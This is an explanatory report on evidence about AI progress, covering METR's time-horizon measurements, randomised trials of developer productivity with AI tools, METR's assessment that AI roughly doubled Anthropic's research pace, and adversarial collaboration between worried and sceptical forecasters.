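At 50% success, the time horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew almost as fast as the one on METR's benchmark, from a much lower starting point. At 80% success, it hardly grew. The 80% figures are rough because they are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than the data cover, but they agree with Naam's finding of slow growth. One possible reason for the slow growth is that models fail short real tasks because of unclear instructions or missing context, which a better model doesn't necessarily fix.

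Someone who expects AI to transform research soon can therefore point to the 50% row, and someone who doubts it can point to the 80% row. Which row is more relevant depends on how easily people can spot a failure. If a researcher can check an agent's work in a minute and start again, a 50% success rate may be very useful. The type of work also matters, since OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models.

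If the real-world gap stayed at 33-fold, it would delay every date in the earlier table by about 20 months, assuming a four-month doubling time. Naam notes that exponential growth makes up a hundredfold gap in seven doublings. His case for much longer timelines therefore depends on the gap continuing to grow, and the public data that show the gap growing cover less than a year.

Other tests support his view that benchmark gains carry over poorly to real work. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index, tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). METR has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI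 tools than without them.

METR also warns that horizons vary widely between kinds of work. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those on the graph, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models interpret images poorly. The METR author adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

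The METR author says that an 80% success rate is far too low for some tasks, which are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures have serious consequences or are hard to notice. The curve for a model with a 12-hour horizon implies a 98% horizon of about eight minutes, but that figure is unreliable. METR has no reliable way to estimate such horizons, since measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very varied tasks at each length, with almost no scoring errors. He also cautions that doubling the horizon does not halve the human work, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

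He still defends the slope of the trend, which he thinks matters more than any model's exact horizon. Nine months after the paper, he stood by the estimate that horizons double every six to seven months and will reach a working month by about 2030. But he noted that they had grown about sixfold in those nine months, or doubled every three and a half months. Even if growth returned to the old pace after GPT-6 Astra, horizons would reach a working month in late 2027.

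### Who has changed their mind

Several people who follow the graph have shortened their timelines. Kokotajlo said in November 2026 that "the intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, "will be happening in 2027 after all". Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had earlier said publicly that she underestimated AI progress, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes both and attributes the change of mood mainly to METR's report that month on the pace of research at Anthropic. It adds that even most people who worry about such risks expect them in a few years.

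The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks these changes are in the right direction but came late. He asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what the companies were already publishing. He also worries that some people are overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He says he disagrees with the AI Futures Project, and puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research that year at somewhat under 50%. Cotra thinks the debate most needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

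## METR's trial of developer productivity

METR's time-horizon graph measures models working alone. In 2025 METR also ran a randomised trial of people working with AI, in which experienced developers did their normal work, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

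### The design and the result

The 16 developers regularly contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Earlier studies had often counted output, such as lines of code, which AI can inflate without anyone getting more done. This trial guarded against that by having developers list their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI.

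When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. They reported how long each task took, including any changes that reviewers asked for, and the average was two hours.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
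|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% shorter | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 119 minutes |

The raw times were 34% longer with AI, but by chance the AI group had received slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

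log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F*

*T* is the time the task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, a proxy for the task's difficulty. A 19% increase in time corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% longer to 39% longer. Even the lower end is 26 percentage points from the developers' forecast, so the trial is strong evidence that these developers did not get the expected savings. The evidence that AI slowed them down is weaker, because there were only 16 developers, the interval nearly reaches zero, and it widened somewhat when Becker and colleagues also accounted for chance in who took part.

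### Looking for a mistake in the trial

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence against six, most of which were possible flaws in the trial.

- Developers might have ignored the rules. In screen recordings, they used AI on three of 54 tasks where METR had forbidden it, and left it unused on about 16% of the tasks where METR allowed it.
- They might have dropped hard tasks when they couldn't use AI. Developers who finished everything still took 21% longer with it.
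- They might have misreported their times. On the tasks with usable recordings, the length of the recordings gave a 25% slowdown and the reported times gave 24%.
- They might have used outdated models, but most used models that were at or near the frontier at the time.

The evidence supported five other explanations. Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may be why they kept using it when they were free to stop. They knew their projects very well, and AI seemed to slow them more on familiar kinds of task. The projects were large and complex. The models were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. The models also lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors rely on, such as which odd-looking line of code has to stay to keep the project compatible with older software. Becker and colleagues warn that they had too little data to be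 confident about any single explanation.

They also wrote that the trial doesn't show that AI fails to speed up most developers, that it is no use outside software, or that future models won't help in the same setting. They thought better ways of using the tools available at the time might have produced a speed-up.

### Hype, skill or a snapshot

Gary Marcus, who usually cited coding as his example of a successful use of generative AI, called the trial shocking. Marcus (2025) wrote in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* that the result would be "a serious blow to generative AI's flagship use case" if it was general and replicable. Neither had been established, because the trial covered one unusual group of developers and nobody had repeated it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said the result had lengthened his timelines somewhat.

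Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, was surprised by the result but attributed part of it to skill with the tools. He was fairly sure he knew people who had learned to use them well and now worked much faster. The entrepreneur Emmett Shear went further, arguing that the trial measured people who were still learning Cursor and provided almost no evidence about experienced users. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and only one, who worked faster with AI, seemed to have more than 50 hours of practice with it.

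The trial's data only weakly support this explanation. Developers did not improve noticeably over their first 50 hours with Cursor, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks barely changed the result. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. This person had worked more slowly with AI. Counting both people as experienced users changes that group's estimate from a speed-up of about 25% to roughly zero. This removes most of the best evidence that practice helps, though two people are too few to settle the question.

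If inexperience with Cursor was the main cause of the slowdown, the expert forecasters should have predicted it. METR had told them that only a quarter of the developers had used Cursor, an underestimate, and they still expected time savings of nearly 40%.

The economist Anders Humlum saw the trial as a correction to earlier research, which had relied on self-reports or on narrow, self-contained tasks. He told Fortune that many real tasks are harder than "just typing into ChatGPT".

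Others regarded the trial as a snapshot of early 2025, which is also how METR described it. Developers had done most of the tasks by the end of March, and better models came out before METR published the results. People who hold this view should expect a repeat with newer models to show a speed-up, whereas people who blame the slowdown on the size and strictness of the projects should expect a smaller change.

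### Why test scores can rise while developers slow down

When the trial began, the best models could solve about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The benchmark counts a solution as correct if it passes automated tests. The maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts also care about documentation, style, new tests, and whether the next person can understand the code.

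METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated test results with manual review on 18 tasks from two projects in the trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, passed the automated tests on 38% of its attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found none that a maintainer could accept without further work. Solutions that passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of work, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the tasks from scratch.

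A later study by METR (2026) had four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI solutions without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' inconsistency, as they accepted only 68% of the human solutions that their projects had adopted. Because they had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to feedback, METR does not treat the gap between passing tests and being accepted as a fixed limit on what the models can do. It says the gap makes the 2025 slowdown "slightly less surprising".

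"Slightly" is about right, because unfinished work can still save time. METR estimated that the 15 solutions it reviewed needed 42 minutes of further work on average, compared with 78 minutes to do the task from scratch. Starting from the model's attempt would therefore save a developer time unless prompting, waiting, and working out what was wrong took more than 36 minutes. The estimates are rough, and the people who made them were not maintainers of those projects.

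In the trial, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up the model's output, and 4% waiting for it. Three-quarters of them said they read every line the AI wrote. Reviewing, cleaning up and waiting took about 15 minutes of a 119-minute task, not counting the time spent writing prompts. To avoid slowing developers down, AI had to save them more than that on writing code and looking things up, which they could already do quickly in their own projects.

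Familiarity also affects how the trial compares with the time-horizon graph, because the graph's human times come from people who were new to each project. Suppose a task takes a newcomer an hour and a maintainer ten minutes. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete about half of such tasks, but a maintainer could spend the same ten minutes explaining the task and checking the answer.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour, and it passed the tests 38% of the time on tasks that took *maintainers* 1.3 hours on average. On automated tests alone, it did about as well on the maintainers' work as you would expect from the graph. The extra requirements that the tests leave out therefore seem a more likely explanation, although the sample of 18 tasks leaves a lot of room for error.

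Automatic scores can also be too high or too low for other reasons. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, with scores inflated by problems that appeared in models' training data. OpenAI also points out that tests written for one particular fix can reject other correct solutions, which lowers scores.

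### The repeat and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., February 2026) reported that the data had become unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some developers refused to take part because the coin flip would forbid AI on half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

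If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will underestimate its benefit. For example, suppose AI saves 4% of the time on four out of five tasks and 50% on the fifth, and all five would take equally long without AI. The average saving is about 13%, but if developers submit only the first four tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 4%, however many people take part.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
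|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Repeat, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Repeat, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Both confidence intervals from the repeat trial include zero. The interval for the returning developers also overlaps the one from the first trial, so these results alone are not enough to show that anything changed.

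Some people reported the result much more confidently. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. The posts used the figure for ten returning developers, left out the interval and the warning, and ignored the 4% for the much larger group of new developers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, makes the opposite mistake. It says the repeat left the original developers' estimate "essentially unchanged", when it had gone from 19% longer to 18% shorter.

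METR's view that the repeat underestimates the benefit assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will help with. The first trial gives reason to doubt this, because its developers were wrong even about whether AI helped overall. But they may still be able to tell which tasks it helps with *more*. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained the most had a speed-up of 25%. A further calculation, deliberately biased towards high values, gave a speed-up of about 20%.

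These figures suggest that the missing tasks hide a moderate benefit rather than an enormous one. But no reanalysis can recover data on tasks that nobody submitted or on developers who refused to take part, and those developers may have gained the most from AI.

### Felt speed and measured speed

As trials become harder to run, one alternative is to ask people how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

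AI can speed up work by more than it increases the work's value, because people use it for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed about the survey responded, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier results, though they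 might also have overcorrected.

Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI than without it. These were different people doing different work, so both findings could be right. But the developers in the trial had also believed that AI was speeding them up, even after weeks of using the tools.

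The same doubt applies when AI companies survey their own employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the company's latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, and that METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

Records of people's work avoid some of the problems of relying on memory. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR considers these estimates a soft upper limit on the true gain. The transcripts leave out everything the staff did without AI, and the model's time estimates were usually longer than theirs.

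The transcripts also suggest that trials can miss real gains when people run several agents in parallel. The person with the largest saving had more than two working at once on average. METR's trials timed each task separately, which makes little sense for someone who starts an agent on one task, moves on to another, and comes back later. Some developers in the repeat trial said this was why they no longer knew how to report their hours.

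### Evidence from later in 2026

Data from whole companies also raise doubts about whether faster programming leads to better or more software. *Vibe Coding* cites data from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. Bowley cites another industry report, which found that people wrote code faster but less of it reached production. Neither source randomly assigned developers to use AI, so other changes at these companies could be partly responsible. Both results fit METR's 2025 finding that AI reduced the time developers spent writing code but added time for checking it.

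METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that gave every participant AI, which avoided the problem of people refusing to work without it. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Because METR chose the task, participants could not hold back tasks they would hate to do without AI.

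That is good evidence that newer models help people more on at least one kind of task, though one with a clear numerical goal, where models tend to do best. It can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as working alone, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down as much as the 2025 tools slowed METR's first developers, Fable 5 would make them about 1.5 times as fast as working alone. Nobody appears to have published a reliable randomised estimate of how much any 2026 model helps experienced developers on their own projects, compared with no AI.

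## METR's assessment of AI research speed at Anthropic

METR's trials timed individual programmers. In autumn 2026, METR tried to measure whether AI was speeding up research across a whole company, Anthropic. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them even more. This loop could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but was not involved in the project and did not see the unredacted report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) did not find the results surprising.

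METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI usage and training compute (the processing power used to train models). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

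METR reached its own conclusions, but most of its information came through a few people. In passages thezvi quotes, METR says it worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data for it and did some of the analysis. Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests for data.

### Twice the pace on one index

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Steady progress makes a straight line on this scale, so the slope gives the pace. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that the slope for Anthropic's models since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace.

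Overall, METR thinks the pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x. The estimate depends on which models and methods go into it.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | at least 1.5 |
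| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR, range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The system card for Opus 5.5, the technical account that Anthropic publishes with a model, gives a figure of "at least 1.5", which thezvi cites. That figure did not establish that the pace had doubled, but it doesn't rule it out. Infobae reports that METR attributes the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 to its data on newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express gives the codenames of these three models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

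The unreleased models also help distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that progress otherwise continued as before. In the spring, Anthropic fitted a line through its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. A year containing one such jump would bring 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the old pace, but if nothing else changed, the average over two years would be only 1.2 times that pace. With a lasting change, the ratio would not fall this way, so strong models after Mythos Preview are evidence for one.

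Comparing Anthropic only with its own past may exaggerate the speed-up, because Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals. Todd, a writer on AI, described an early version of this problem in the spring. Ramez Naam had converted Anthropic's index scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google, and found that Mythos Preview was on trend. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the model looked like six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reply on Todd's blog pointed out that the underlying data were the same.

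METR's estimate for all developers is 1.4, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations for the gap possible. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation accounts for the whole gap, the earlier pace was about 36% higher than the index shows (1.9 divided by 1.4).

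A comparison with an earlier period would make the speed-up look larger. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it comes after that change. If Anthropic's models had followed the industry's trend, a further 1.9-fold speed-up would make the current pace about 3.6 times the 2022 to 2024 pace.

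### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by growing its training compute faster than before. Anthropic could still be using far more compute every year. But if compute grew at the same rate before and after October 2025, that growth would explain steady progress, not a change in pace.

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, though it calls this figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI.

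Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. In informal polls, people using the best internal model reported an average twelvefold gain, double what staff had reported a few months earlier when using Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR gave the polls very little weight because people answered them with little effort and because one person's gain differs from a gain for the whole company.

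METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse questions, and cited its own research showing that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Developers in its 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. But even if the surveys are wrong by a large factor, staff could still be working much faster. Interviewees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, and METR saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

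### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

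These terms were looser than the ones Anthropic agreed to in October for a separate arrangement, METR's embedded evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the October terms allow limited redactions, which METR can publicly challenge.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. This argument is reasonable, but it applies most strongly to the evidence that outsiders most need in order to check whether AI caused the speed-up.

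Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter. METR writes that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Members of METR's team disagreed with one another, though most of those who worked on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled.

That shift is itself some evidence, because METR's staff had reasons to expect otherwise. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, they reasoned that new ideas get harder to find and progress depends partly on compute, so a large overall speed-up would need a remarkable increase in something else. Ryan Greenblatt, whom thezvi cites as an example of low expectations, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who doubted a claim until they saw the data are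 more persuasive than people who believed it all along. But an outsider can't tell how much the data changed the minds of METR's staff and how much the interpretation they heard from Anthropic's researchers did.

Thezvi had already changed his mind substantially before the report, so he changed his view only slightly in response to it. He and Cotra both think the report is roughly correct, and they differ mainly in what they believed beforehand.

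### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, it has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its overall capabilities progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
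2. The speed-up is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic said in the document for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

METR's findings support her on the second condition, which requires only that AI be a plausible cause. METR thinks it is the main one. The first condition is a closer call. The index estimate is slightly below 2, and its confidence interval extends well to either side. METR's doubling also applies to well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. Finally, the policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate as its baseline, so if Anthropic's pace before October 2025 was unusually slow, as METR thinks possible, a faster period might be the right comparison.

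However, the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic *expects*. A company that measures 1.9 and sees no obstacle to going faster would find it hard to say that it doesn't expect 2. Cotra's reading is therefore more natural, although one could defend Anthropic's wording.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk report that Anthropic published in August. It agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. METR also thought the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming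 weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

### Why a doubling implies much faster researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Her first step separates progress into two parts, better methods and more training compute. Let *s* be the yearly growth from better methods and *c* the yearly growth from compute, both on a logarithmic scale so that they add up. If compute keeps growing as before and total progress doubles, the new growth from methods, *s′*, must satisfy

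*s′* + *c* = 2(*s* + *c*), so *s′*/*s* = 2 + *c*/*s*

If compute used to contribute half as much to progress as methods did, methods must now improve 2.5 times as fast as before. If the two contributed equally, methods must improve 3 times as fast. These figures match Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

In the second step, she assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter about equally in finding better methods. Progress on methods then grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic has already used up easy ones at the faster pace. She means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, including the thinking, not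 that each has a team of ten.

Cotra points out that this is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. But the calculation can give a wide range of answers. If methods and compute contribute equally, a speed-up of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, requires only about 2.6 times as much labour, while a speed-up of 3 requires 25 times as much. The result also depends on how much experiments contribute to finding methods. If labour counted for two-thirds of that work instead of half, a threefold improvement would need about five times as much labour instead of nine. Since METR considers the polls very weak evidence, their agreement with a figure that varies this much with the assumptions adds little.

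### If the pace stays constant, and if it compounds

Cotra writes in the subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. A simple calculation shows how a doubling of speed could lead to this forecast. Progress that used to take Anthropic two years most recently took one. If each further block of that much progress takes half as long as the one before, the next takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on, for a total of less than 12 months however many blocks there are.

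More generally, if each block takes a fraction *q* of the time the previous one took, calculated progress becomes infinite after 12 × *q* / (1 − *q*) months. That is 12 months at *q* = 0.5 and four years at *q* = 0.8. At *q* = 1 the pace stays constant, so calculated progress never becomes infinite. Real progress can't be infinite, so the rule must have broken down by the calculated date. The table shows how many years of progress at the old pace Anthropic would make under each rule, starting in October 2026.

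| Rule | By October 2027 | By October 2028 | By October 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old pace | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Constant doubled pace (*q* = 1) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Mild compounding (*q* = 0.8) | 2.6 | 6.2 | 12.5 |
| Naive compounding (*q* = 0.5) | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Even a constant doubled pace would be a big change, because the progress expected by 2032 on the old trend would arrive by 2029. But the forecast of superintelligence within a year requires strong compounding, and the evidence for that is thin because it comes from a single change of pace, part of which METR attributes to causes other than AI.

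The same calculation would already have failed once. Epoch AI's index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. Someone who assumed that each block from then on would take half as long as the last would have expected runaway progress by about April 2026. Instead, METR could treat March 2024 to October 2025 as having a single rate. Cotra could fairly reply that the earlier speed-up came from one invention, reasoning models, whereas AI that does research can improve with every new model and so speed up the next.

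The dispute over the feedback loop is mainly about whether AI's help improves fast enough. On the assumptions that gave nine times as much labour for a doubled pace, a fourfold pace would need methods to improve seven times as fast, and so 49 times as much labour. Naive compounding requires a fourfold pace within months. If researchers' productivity doubled every four months, roughly as the staff polls suggest, going from nine to 49 times as much labour would take about ten months, and longer once ideas became harder to find. Because of those diminishing returns, progress would also gradually slow down again if AI's help stopped improving.

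Some evidence suggests that the loop is fairly strong. METR saw no significant limit in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times and isn't confident. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on how much research Claude leads. He expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation by the end of that year is plausible.

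Doubts about the feedback loop are older than the assessment. In a July note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. A faster pace today does not answer that question, since the pace can double and then stop rising. Naam's comparison of benchmark forecasts with results inside OpenAI also gives reason for doubt, because agents there had improved much more slowly at reliably finishing real tasks than benchmarks implied. Newsroom America reported that public models did much worse in METR's November tests on tasks that call for judgement. Choosing research directions also takes judgement, and AECI could miss this weakness because it concentrates on tasks that are easy to check.

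If METR repeated its assessment in October 2027, it could probably distinguish runaway progress from a return to the old pace, but it would have difficulty detecting mild compounding. By then, a constant pace would produce two years of progress and mild compounding would produce 2.6, both within METR's current interval of 1.5 to 2.8 years. The difference would be much easier to detect a year later, when the totals would be four years and 6.2 years.

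## Adversarial collaboration between worried and sceptical experts

If METR repeats its assessment of Anthropic in 2027, people who disagree about the feedback loop could interpret the new figures in as many ways as the old ones. They would have less room to do so if they agreed beforehand what each figure would mean. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree reach such an agreement by designing a test together and committing, before seeing any data, to how the possible results should affect their views.

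### Kahneman's proposal

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration as an alternative to exchanging critiques and replies in journals, which seldom leads either side to concede anything. The opponents look for a test both accept as fair and agree on what each outcome would mean, and a neutral arbiter helps settle disputes about the design and the data. Kahneman tried this in a dispute about how people misjudge probabilities, with Barbara Mellers as the arbiter. More recently, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues described the goal as "decisive tests" in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.

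Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary study but thought the result was better. They rarely gave up their original theories, but often came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem. One wrote that people "don't seem to change their minds much. They just open them a little wider." Everyone who responded came from a project that had finished or nearly finished, so the survey leaves out collaborations that broke down.

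### Eight weeks of discussion about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute adapted adversarial collaboration to the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) defines such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. Nobody can test this question by experiment, so the participants looked for cruxes, which are questions with answers by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100.

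The institute chose 22 people because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1% in an earlier tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

Participants debated on an online forum and in about 35 moderated one-hour video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

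| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. The discussions explain at most part of this change. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

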